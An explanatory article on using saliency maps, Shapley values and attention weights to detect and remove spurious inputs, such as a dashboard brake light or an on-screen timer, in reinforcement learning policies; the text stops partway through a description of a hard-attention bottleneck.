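# Saliency and Attention as Tools for Finding and Removing Spurious Inputs in Reinforcement Learning Policies

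## Which inputs a policy uses and which it should use

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Training produces a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that chooses an action based on what the program observes. A policy can earn high reward while relying on something it should ignore, such as an on-screen clock or the colour of a background, and then fail when that feature changes. Saliency and attention methods estimate how strongly each part of the observation influences the policy. A saliency method gives each part an importance score, and a saliency map shows the scores as a heat map over the image. Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute to set how strongly they pass on each part of their input. Designers use both to decide which inputs to mask (hide or replace with an uninformative value), which to delete, and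 which to train the policy to ignore.

A small maze from *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023), built to show how policies come to rely on spurious inputs, illustrates the basic terms. The agent, the part that acts, starts at the left end of a corridor and has to reach one of two goals, green or purple, at the right end. At every step it receives an observation, which contains its location and, at the starting cell only, a coloured signal that shows which goal is correct. It can store earlier observations. An input is any part of the observation that can be identified on its own, so location and signal are two separate inputs. The agent's actions are moves to a neighbouring cell. After each action, the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a reward: +1 for the goal that matches the signal, −1 for the other goal, and −0.1 for every step.

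The policy turns these inputs into a move. OpenAI's introductory tutorial *Part 1* explains that when only a few actions are possible, the network typically gives each one a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Almost every method also uses a value function, which gives the total future reward the agent can expect from its current situation if it follows its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, defines it as V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where s is the situation, the r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the maze, the value is close to +1 just before the right goal and close to −1 just before the wrong one.

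The classic example of a policy that relies on the wrong input comes from imitation learning, which uses no reward and trains the policy to copy an expert's recorded actions.

### A brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Network A receives images showing the dashboard and the view through the windscreen. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when the light is on. B brakes for pedestrians because it cannot see the light and has to rely on the view of the road.

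An invented example shows why training error does not reveal the problem. In a recording of 1,000 frames, the light agrees with the pedal in 990, and in the other 10 the driver is starting to brake but the light is still dark. A policy that copies the light is right in 99 per cent of frames. But it is wrong whenever braking should start, and since only braking turns the light on, it will never brake. Testing on held-out recordings does not help, because the light agrees with the pedal just as often in those. In a comparable experiment by de Haan and colleagues with the video game Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse.

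Distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, exposes the fault. The human's actions determine when the light is on in the recordings, but the policy's own actions determine it on the road. This changes the link between the light and braking but not the link between pedestrians and the need to brake. The light is a spurious input, one that predicts the right action in training but stops doing so under a change that the designer cares about. The rule "brake when the light is on" is a shortcut, a rule that relies on a spurious input and still does well in training. The general name for this error, in which a learned policy treats a correlate of the correct action as its cause, is causal confusion.

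*Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which studies language-model agents that choose between software tools, gives a way to measure the hidden fault. It groups examples by both the correct answer and the spurious input, then measures reliance on the shortcut as R_max − R_avg, where R_max is the error of the worst group and R_avg is the average error over all examples. In the invented driving data, the average error is 1 per cent and the error in the group "should brake, light dark" is 100 per cent, a gap of 99 points. However, designers can compute this gap only if they already suspect a particular input, and they use saliency to find such inputs.

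### Three questions about one input

It is easy to confuse whether an input influences the policy, whether it predicts the right action in the training data, and whether it causally matters to the task. The brake light influences network A and predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly, but it doesn't matter to driving, because removing the bulb wouldn't change when the car should brake. Whether an input matters to the task depends on the object it shows, not on the pixels, since painting a pedestrian out of the camera image doesn't remove the pedestrian from the road.

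An input can predict an outcome without affecting it, because recorded data show only which things occurred together. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Observing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes also gives evidence about the season, and therefore about rain and how slippery the pavement is. Setting the sprinkler to ten minutes by hand gives no evidence about the season or rain. Setting a variable from outside to see what changes is called an intervention. In the maze, an agent that follows the best policy and reaches the green goal always receives +1. An agent placed at the green goal from outside may receive +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour.

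Interventions can settle both the causal question and the question of influence, but each requires observing a different driver. To test whether the light matters to good driving, de Haan and colleagues suggest setting it on or off and watching the expert, whose braking would not change. To test whether the light influences network A, one sets it on or off in the picture and watches the network, whose braking would change. Saliency scores estimate how one trained network responds to its inputs, not whether the task requires those inputs.

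*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time. Yet as the ball approached, the saliency map showed the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. The map described this particular policy and does not imply that the ball is irrelevant to Pong. The paper interprets the policy as exploiting the fully predictable movements of the ball and opponent.

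Leaving prediction aside, an input falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the policy uses it and whether the task needs it. A task needs an input if no policy can do well without it across the situations the policy has to handle.

| | The task needs the input | The task does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy uses it** | The pedestrian ahead, for network B | The white background, for a robot that takes books off a shelf |
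| **The policy does not use it** | The starting signal, for a maze agent that has settled on fixed routes | The brake light, for network B |

The robot, from *CUPID* (2025), learned from demonstrations of two ways to extract a book, each of which appeared more often with one background colour. Against a white background, the robot often pulled the target book out horizontally even when another book lay on top, which then fell. It succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Selecting demonstrations to weaken the link between background and extraction method raised the success rate to 84 per cent without masking the background. A rival method, which trained classifiers to distinguish failed states from successful ones, seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which is correlated with failure but does not cause the wrong pull.

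The maze agent has the opposite fault. Once it always goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, its location alone shows which goal is right, and the policy can ignore the signal. This is optimal as long as nothing disturbs the route. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, so that the agent slid from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns from the current policy's attempts, could no longer choose the right goal. Their score on the icy maze first rose with training, then fell as they settled into fixed routes. Agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that also reuses older attempts, kept working when they stored 100,000 past experiences but did worse when they stored only the last 10,000. The agents developed the fault because their experience was too narrow, not because anyone had planted a misleading cue.

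A saliency map can at best show which row of the table an input belongs in, that is, whether the policy uses it. The column, whether the policy should use it, depends on the task. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) points out that the colours of objects are irrelevant in Pong but separate the vulnerable ghosts from the dangerous ones in Ms. Pac-Man. The rows are not sharply divided either, because a policy can use an input at some moments and not others. In the Pong agent whose map otherwise did not highlight the ball, the highlighting centred on the ball once the agent had played its winning shot.

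### Four kinds of suspect input

The inputs to remove are often described as causally unrelated to the task, meaning that their values don't affect its later states or rewards. *Spurious Tool Use* defines its spurious attributes in nearly those terms. This description fits some suspect inputs much better than others.

Pure noise is the clearest example of a spurious input to remove. De Haan and colleagues replaced one entry of the observation with random numbers in the comparison runs for some of their simulated tasks. Deleting such an entry loses nothing, and the main danger of keeping it is that it will match the right action by chance in a small dataset.

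An effect of the agent's own past action, such as the brake light, is only partly spurious. The light doesn't affect the car's motion, and in that narrow sense it is unrelated to driving. But braking turns it on, so it carries information about what the agent has just done. A rule that deleted every effect of past actions would also remove the speedometer, which a driver needs.

A policy can use a proxy in place of a relevant input because the two are correlated, often through a common cause. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine a car trained in sunny California that learns to associate blue sky with safety. Fair weather would cause both the blue sky and the dry road. In *Spurious Tool Use*, factual questions came with an empty pair of answer tags and typically called for a web search, while mathematics problems called for a Python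 interpreter. When the tags appeared on a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web. Neither the sky nor the tags affect the task, but some proxies do. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is a proxy for the ball's position because it follows the ball, and it also affects later rewards by hitting the ball back.

The description does not fit a relevant input that the policy uses in the wrong way. The maze agent needs its location to find its way, but it also wrongly treats that location as a record of the signal's colour. Masking the location would remove both uses, so the fix has to come from training. Suau and colleagues found that replacing the agent's action with a random one 20 per cent of the time kept PPO's performance on the icy maze from degrading, though random noise was not enough in another of their mazes. In a follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) argues that the advantage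 function, a standard training quantity that compares an action's expected return with the policy's average, also weakens such habits.

These kinds overlap. In the original brake-light example, the light is an after-effect of braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the road hazard as a common cause that makes the expert brake and activates the light, which makes the light a proxy for the hazard. Both accounts are correct, and a designer who wants to remove an input gains little from deciding between them. The designer needs to know what other information the policy would lose with that input.

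### From a score to a repaired policy

A designer who wants to find and remove a spurious input can work through a loop:

1. Score the inputs of the trained policy.
2. Form a hypothesis about what the policy does with an input that scores high.
3. Intervene: change that input, leave the others alone, and check whether the actions change as the hypothesis predicts.
4. Remove the input by masking or deleting it, or break its correlation with the right action in the training data.
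5. Retrain.
6. Retest under the change that worries the designer, such as new levels, another opponent or a different road.

Scoring and intervening address influence. The retest is what bears on need, and only for the situations that it includes.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, followed much of this loop with Sonic the Hedgehog, a video game in which the character runs sideways through a level. They trained agents on 47 levels, with reward for horizontal progress, and tested them on 11 unseen ones. Saliency maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen. The researchers hypothesized that the agent used the timer to track its progress, because the levels unfold the same way every time. They then trained an agent on the scoreboard alone, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. The scoreboard was therefore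 enough to predict good actions in training, but this does not establish that the original agent had used it. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, mean reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

Removing the timer raised test scores by about a tenth, but they stayed far below the 5,000 points of training. The rectangle probably left other shortcuts in place. The saliency maps had also highlighted clouds and background textures, which were still visible. These slide backwards as the character moves forwards, so they also track progress.

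## How saliency scores are computed

The formula used to compute a saliency map partly determines whether the map highlights, for example, the timer or the background clouds in a Sonic game. Formulas differ in how they change an input and in which output they measure, and for some policies they give completely different results about which input matters.

Saliency scores can be computed by hand for a hypothetical Pong policy that observes only two numbers, the height b of the ball and the height e of the opponent's paddle. Its logit for moving up is u = 2e, so it ignores the ball. In the training games, the opponent follows the ball perfectly, so b and e are equal in every frame, and both average 0, the middle of the screen. In one frame both are 3, so the logit is 6. A saliency score meant to show which inputs the policy uses should credit only e.

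### Gradients

The simplest saliency score for an input xᵢ is |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the absolute rate at which an output f changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The output can be a logit or the value function. For the Pong policy, the derivatives with respect to (b, e) are (0, 2), which is correct.

Gradients take little compute because backpropagation, the procedure used to compute a network's training updates, finds the derivatives for all inputs in one backward pass, however many pixels there are. Backpropagation needs access to the network's internals. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore classify gradient maps as specific to one type of model, while methods that only compare outputs work on any policy.

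A gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in the current input. Suppose a driving network brakes whenever the brightness of the dashboard light exceeds 0.5. When the light is fully on, at brightness 1, a tiny change in brightness doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero even though the light alone decides whether the car brakes.

On images, gradient maps also tend to be noisy. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, trained an agent to fetch a green object in a small grid room that also held a yellow and a blue distractor, and the agent succeeded every time. Five kinds of gradient map put noticeable weight on things unrelated to the task, while maps from the perturbation methods described below mainly highlighted the agent and its target. This is evidence against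 gradient maps only if the policy ignored the distractors, which a perfect success rate doesn't establish.

Several variants aim to produce clearer maps. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM stops at an inner layer whose units form small images called feature maps. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, drops negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the frame. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared these methods by eye on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients mixed a lot of noise with the important features, and guided backpropagation gave the steadiest maps. Grad-CAM failed to show the submarine's oxygen bar in Seaquest.

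Guided backpropagation also helped the researchers find mistakes in their own code. One agent was already scoring more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, so nothing in its rewards suggested a problem. But the gradients in the part of the network that estimates value were strong and chaotic, and the researchers traced this to a wrongly connected layer and a faulty merge.

Adebayo and colleagues argued, based on image classifiers, that guided backpropagation partly redraws the edges in the picture, because its maps look similar when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Rosynski and colleagues reject this objection for reinforcement learning because better-trained agents gave maps with stronger contrast. This is evidence that the maps depend on training to some degree, but much weaker evidence that they highlight the inputs the policy uses.

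### Blurring one patch at a time

Perturbation methods change part of the input by a visible amount and run the network again. The best-known version comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. To score the point (i, j) in a frame I, it first blends the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I) ⊙ M(i, j)

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A(I) is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M(i, j) is a mask that peaks at the chosen point and falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the peak is 1, the mask is about 0.6 five pixels from the point and 0.14 at ten. The result is the original frame with a soft blur around the chosen point. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels and makes its position less certain.

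The score is half the squared change in the logits:

S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of logits for all actions and I′ is the input with the smudge. If a smudge moves two logits from (2, 0) to (1, 1), the score is ½(1 + 1) = 1. These agents had a memory of earlier frames, and the method smudges only the current one, so the score leaves out anything the agent already remembers about the ball.

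A second map uses the value function in place of the logits:

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

The paper shows the policy's map in blue and the value map in red, and the two often differ. In Space Invaders, the policy's map highlighted the alien that the agent was about to aim at. The value map highlighted the same alien later, shortly before the agent earned the reward for hitting it. A designer looking for spurious inputs should start with the policy's map, since an input can change the predicted reward without changing any action.

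The computing time goes into running the network repeatedly. The frames measured 80 by 80 pixels, and the method scored every fifth pixel in each direction, for a total of 256 points. One map therefore takes 257 runs of the network, and mapping every frame of a 2,000-frame video takes about half a million.

The researchers used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities did. However, adding the same amount to every logit raises the score while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. If a smudge adds 1 to each of four logits, the score is 2 even though the agent behaves exactly as before. Xing and colleagues use a variant that avoids this by taking the KL divergence between the action probabilities before and after the smudge. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

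The two-number Pong policy has no image to blur, but we can replace an input with its average, 0. Replacing e takes the logit from 6 to 0, for a score of ½ × 6² = 18. Replacing b doesn't change the logit, so its score is 0. The scores (0, 18) are again the right answer. Scores are only comparable within one method, so the 18 can't be compared with the gradient's 2.

### Masking whole objects

A smudge a few pixels wide can leave a large object almost intact. Object saliency, which Iyer and colleagues introduced in 2018, hides one whole object at a time. Its score uses the action value Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give the score as

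S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

where â is the action the agent chose and s′ is the situation without the object. Because the score keeps its sign, it also shows whether the object made the chosen action look better or worse, which a squared score hides.

Pong has only two paddles and a ball, so an object-based saliency map takes four runs of the network, compared with 257 for blurring. However, the designer first needs a program that finds the objects, and anything the program misses gets no score. For example, scoring only the paddles and ball would not reveal that a policy relies on the background colour.

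### Scores for one chosen action

Puri and colleagues argue that these scores mix up an input's effect on the chosen action with its effect on everything else. In one of their chess positions, White moves a bishop to a square where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects another white piece. White's queen plays no part in the move, but removing it makes every white move worse, so earlier methods mark the queen as important. Removing one black pawn leaves the chosen move exactly as good as before but makes another bishop move much better, and a score that adds up changes over all actions counts that improvement.

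Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), works in three steps:

1. Turn the action values into shares, P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and compute Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), the drop in the chosen action's share when the input is gone.
2. Compute shares among the other actions only, and measure how much these change by their KL divergence D. Convert this to K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if nothing changed and approaches 0 as the change grows.
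3. Combine the two in a harmonic mean, S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low whenever either part is low.

An invented position with three legal moves illustrates each step. The chosen move has a Q-value of 2, and the other two each have a Q-value of 1. The value of the position, V, is the Q-value of the best available move.

| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | ½(V − V′)² | Drop in Q of the chosen move | SARFA |
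|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |

The value score does not distinguish the three pieces. The drop in Q correctly gives the pawn a score of zero but still gives the queen a positive one. SARFA gives the queen zero, because subtracting 1 from every Q-value leaves the shares unchanged. Its second step, the penalty for affecting other moves, lowers the pawn's score by only 0.04, from 0.50. With just two other moves that start out equal, D cannot exceed 0.69, so K stays above 0.59. The penalty can be larger in real chess, where there are usually dozens of legal moves, than in an Atari game with a handful of actions.

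Puri and colleagues tested their choice of the harmonic mean on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the pieces that mattered. The harmonic mean matched the players' markings better than the ordinary average, the geometric mean or the smaller of the two parts.

### When two inputs can stand in for each other

All the perturbation methods so far change one patch or object at a time. This fails if the policy can get the same information from two places. Suppose the Pong policy has the logit u = max(b, e), again with b = e = 3. Replacing b with 0 leaves the logit at max(0, 3) = 3, and so does replacing e with 0. Both inputs score zero, although replacing both would lower the logit from 3 to 0. The gradient doesn't help, because the function has a kink at b = e, where raising either input raises the logit but lowering either one alone does nothing.

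A designer who trusted these zeros would conclude that the policy uses neither height. The same thing could happen with the timer and the clouds in Sonic. One remedy is to hide inputs in groups, and Shapley values do this systematically.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so each party's Shapley value is one third, despite the difference in seats.

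For a policy, the players are the inputs. Let F be the set of all inputs and v(C) the output when the policy knows only the inputs in the set C. One adds the inputs in a random order, notes how much v changes when input i arrives, and averages over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. With two inputs this becomes

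φ_b = ½ [v(b) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(b, e) − v(e)]

where ∅ means that the policy knows nothing. The scores always add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing, one of four fairness conditions that only Shapley values meet together.

### Two meanings of "unknown"

The formula requires v(b), the policy's output given b but no information about e. A network with an input for e has to receive some number there, and there are two common ways to choose it.

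The first, independent sampling, copies the missing inputs from a randomly chosen frame, regardless of the known inputs. For u = 2e, this gives v(∅) = v(b) = 0, because e averages 0 in both cases, and v(e) = v(b, e) = 6. The Shapley values are therefore 0 for b and 6 for e.

The second is conditional sampling, which copies the missing inputs only from frames that match the known ones. In the training games, b = 3 always occurs with e = 3, so v(b) is now 6. Each input gets ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3, so half the credit goes to an input that the policy never reads.

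For u = max(b, e), independent sampling gives each input a score of 1.5. When both inputs are missing, their values are drawn from the same frame, where they are equal, so v(∅) = 0. If m is the output with one input known, each score is ½(m − 0) + ½(3 − m) = 1.5, whatever m is. The scores are lower if the two missing heights are drawn from different frames. For example, if the heights are 3 or −3 with equal probability, v(∅) rises to 1.5 and each score falls to 0.75.

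| Scores for (b, e) | u = 2e | u = max(b, e) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | undefined |
| Replace one input with 0, half the squared change | (0, 18) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley, independent sampling | (0, 6) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Shapley, conditional sampling | (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Independent sampling is the only method here that gives a usable answer for both policies, but computing v(b) this way means running the policy on frames that never occurred in training, in which the ball is at height 3 and the opponent's paddle is somewhere else. In 2025 Beechey and colleagues chose conditional sampling for this reason, arguing that a policy's response to an impossible situation has no clear interpretation. They add that neural networks tend to use every input at least a little, so it matters less than it seems whether a method can give exactly zero to unused inputs.

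Their first argument is reasonable, but someone looking for a shortcut still has to use unnatural frames. The policies u = 2e, u = 2b and u = b + e give the same output in every training frame, and conditional sampling scores all of them (3, 3). The only way to find out which rule the policy has learned is to show it a frame where b and e differ, which is unnatural because they are always equal in training. The second argument doesn't help much either, because a designer also needs to know whether the policy uses an input heavily or hardly at all, and conditional sampling can't distinguish the two.

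In another example, by Beechey and colleagues, conditional sampling gives the same scores to two policies that use different inputs. A car passes two junctions, each with a sign that shows a direction and a distance. The first sign points right with 10 miles to go, the second points left with 2 miles to go, and the car follows both. One version of the car reads only the direction and guesses if it can't see it. A second version can also work out the turn from the distance. At the first junction, scores based on how each version would actually respond are (0.5, 0) for direction and distance in the first and (0.25, 0.25) in the second. Conditional sampling gives (0.25, 0.25) for both. A designer would want to tell the two apart if the distance display were faulty, because only the second version can use the distance to choose a turn.

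### Behaviour, performance and prediction

A Shapley value divides up whatever output the designer chooses, so the meaning of the score depends on that choice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) separates three outputs that earlier applications had often confused.

A behaviour score divides up the probability of an action. For a set C of known inputs, v(C) is the average probability the policy gives the action across all the situations it visits that match those inputs.

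A performance score divides up the reward the agent earns. Here v(C) is the expected total reward if the agent acts on partial knowledge in the situation under study and on full knowledge everywhere else. At the car's first junction, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the sign affects the turn but not the reward. Each input has a behaviour score of 0.25 and a performance score of 0. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected reward is 9 with the sign and 4 without it, so direction and distance get 2.5 each.

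Performance scores come closer than the other scores to measuring whether the task needs an input, but a policy trained without that input might still perform well.

An input can have a negative performance score and still be necessary for the task. In a simulated taxi task, the agent had to pick up a passenger before driving to the destination, and seeing the destination got a negative score before the pickup. The score was negative because Shapley values average over cases in which other inputs are missing, and an agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is tends to drive to the destination too early. Without the destination input, the agent couldn't reliably finish the trip.

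A prediction score divides up the value function's estimate, so it can flag inputs that don't affect behaviour. In a small grid where moving north was always best, the agent's vertical position got a score of −0.5 in one cell because cells further south have a lower expected reward. The agent would have moved north regardless of its position. The red value maps for Atari carry the same risk because they also measure the value estimate rather than the choice of action.

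### What to put in an input's place

Every method except the plain gradient has to replace the hidden input with something, and no replacement is neutral.

A constant is the simplest replacement value, but the policy responds to it as it would to any other input. Painting the dashboard brake light black gives the network the same input as a light that is off. In frames where the light is already off, this changes nothing, so the light scores zero even if the network relies on it. The same happens in the Pong policy u = 2e when the opponent's paddle is at height 0. Scoring many frames, or using more than one replacement value, reduces this problem.

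Replacing pixels with a constant value also creates shapes that weren't there before. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* gives the example of a grey square that makes an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. Training shapes a network's responses only to the kinds of images in its training data, so a large change in output may occur because the altered image is unusual, not because information was lost.

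Blurring was meant to limit this, since it adds no new colours or hard edges. But blurring a uniform area leaves it unchanged, so a blur map for the book-pulling robot would show little or no saliency in the middle of the white background that misled it. Blur scores are therefore much less informative about large areas of one colour than about where small objects are.

One could instead use a special value that means "missing". As Beechey and colleagues point out, there is no reason to expect an agent to interpret this value correctly unless it appeared during training. Training a separate policy for every set of available inputs avoids unfamiliar inputs, but each new policy may learn a different rule, in which case the scores would no longer describe the original policy.

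### Cost and current use

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input. Beechey and colleagues describe a four-by-four version of Minesweeper, which has 16 inputs, 65,536 sets of inputs and about 175,000 situations, as near the limit of what is feasible.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that replaces the exact calculation with two trained networks. For behaviour scores, the first network estimates v(C). It receives a situation in which an impossible value marks each missing input, and it learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Since it doesn't receive the missing inputs, its best prediction is the average of those probabilities over the situations that match the known inputs. The impossible value causes no trouble because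 this network, unlike the policy, trains with it. The second network learns to produce scores whose sum over any set C matches v(C) − v(∅). After training, it computes the scores for all inputs in a single run.

They tested this on versions of Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code. With 8 inputs and 53 situations, they could compute the exact answers, and the average squared error fell below 0.01. They then went up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion situations. Training took roughly a million updates per network to settle, whether there were 24, 30 or 36 inputs. But they had no exact values to compare with at that size, and a low training error for the second network shows only that it agrees with the first. FastSVERL also uses conditional sampling, so it would share credit between the ball and the paddle, as the hand calculation does.

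Earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning, including traffic lights, drones and automatic docking, mostly ran the standard SHAP software package on the policy or the value function. SHAP samples inputs as if they were independent. According to Beechey and colleagues (2023), these studies adopted that assumption without examining it. It is arguably the more useful assumption for a designer looking for shortcuts, provided they know some of the test situations are impossible.

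Even 36 inputs is far fewer than the 6,400 pixels of a small Atari frame. Blurring has remained a common reference method for images. Xing and colleagues found it too slow to explain a driving agent in real time, so they used it to train a new policy. They stored between 1,000 and 10,000 of the old policy's blur maps per task. They trained the new policy to choose the same actions as the old one and penalized its gradients wherever the old policy's blur score was low. The new policy's plain gradient maps looked much like blur maps and took a fraction of the time to compute. Because these maps describe the new policy, the designer has to deploy that policy instead of the old one.

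## Attention weights and learned masks

The saliency formulas described so far are applied to a network after training. Some networks also compute attention weights as they run, and drawing these over the image takes almost no extra computation. However, the weights are not reliable measures of importance, because a part of the observation with a small weight can still influence the action, while one with a large weight may not.

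### Queries, keys and values

For each part of the observation, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. (This value has nothing to do with the value function.) The network also produces a query, a list of the same length as the keys. The layer then takes three steps:

1. Multiply the query by each key, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives every part a raw score sᵢ.
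2. Turn the raw scores into weights with a softmax, αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
3. Multiply each value by its weight and add up the results, a = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ. The later layers receive only this sum.

Suppose a driving network has the query (1, 2) and brakes whenever a exceeds 0.5. Its inputs are the sky, the road and the dashboard brake light, and for simplicity each value is a single number.

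| Part | Key | Raw score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Brake light, on | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.84 |

The sum is 0.95, so the car brakes. An attention map of this frame would be bright over the sky, which has 84 per cent of the weight, and nearly dark over the light. Yet the sky contributes nothing to the sum, and the light alone decides the action. If the light goes out and its value drops to 0, the sum falls to 0.11 and the car drives on.

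The content of the sky is irrelevant to this network, but deleting the sky would still change the car's behaviour. The remaining weights have to add up to 1, so the road's weight would rise from 0.11 to 0.73, and the car would brake even with the light off.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

The debate over whether attention weights explain a network's predictions began with text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. For many texts, they also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had picked these weights separately for each text, with the rest of the network fixed, so no trained model had produced them. They added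 that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

Someone looking for spurious inputs needs to know whether a low weight is enough to rule out an input, and it matters little to them whether an explanation is unique. The brake light example shows that a low weight is not enough. Weight times value would be a better score in this small example, but it is only a rough guide in a real network, where later layers may ignore some entries of the sum and amplify others.

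Soft attention uses a softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero, so some of every input gets through. How much this matters in a trained policy has to be tested by experiment.

### Soft attention in Atari agents

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained agents with soft attention on 57 Atari games. Their network turns each frame into a 27 by 20 grid of locations, each with its own key and value. It adds a fixed position code to both, so a query can pick out a kind of object, a place on the screen or a mixture of the two. At every step, the agent's memory of earlier steps produces four queries, and the policy receives the four resulting weighted sums of the values. The median score was 407 per cent of a human player's, compared with 285 per cent for a similar agent without attention, so the attention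 layer didn't reduce performance overall.

To measure the leak, the researchers set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaled the rest. Over 15 runs per setting, the agents kept 88 per cent of their score in Breakout, 89 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, 98 per cent in Space Invaders and 116 per cent in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. The same cutoff would reveal the leak in the driving network, because removing the brake light would stop the car from braking. In these four games, inputs with small weights seem to have contributed little to the score, but the test doesn't show that the inputs with large weights mattered.

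The maps also can't show exactly where on the screen information came from, for two reasons that follow from the network's design. First, given the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list, each grid location draws on about 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame. Second, the layer below the attention has a memory that passes information between neighbouring locations at every step, so information from one edge of the screen can reach the other within about 26 steps. A bright spot over the player's ship could therefore mark information that came from a timer in the corner.

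The policy also receives its previous action and reward without passing them through the attention layer. If the policy just repeated its last action, like the car that brakes when its brake light is on, the attention map would not show this.

One advantage of attention maps over blurring is that they can show when an agent is monitoring an empty part of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent kept its attention on two spots on either side of its ship, which Mott and colleagues call trip wires, and dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. Blurring a spot while it is empty changes almost nothing, so a blur map would not show that the agent is monitoring it.

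The researchers also pasted a fish into the Seaquest video at a place and time where none had appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached and fired at it. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot did not remove it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This intervention shows that the fish affected the agent's actions, but it is weaker evidence about the attention weights, since an agent without attention might have reacted the same way.

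### Keeping ten patches and discarding the rest

A hard bottleneck passes on a few selected inputs and discards the content of the others completely. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built one for a car-racing game and for Doom Take Cover, in which the player dodges fireballs. Their agent chooses an action as follows:

1. Cut the frame, which is 96 pixels wide and high, into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels.
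2. Compute a key and a query from each patch, and let every patch spread a total weight of 1 over all the patches.
3. Add up the weight that each patch receives and keep the ten patches with the highest totals.
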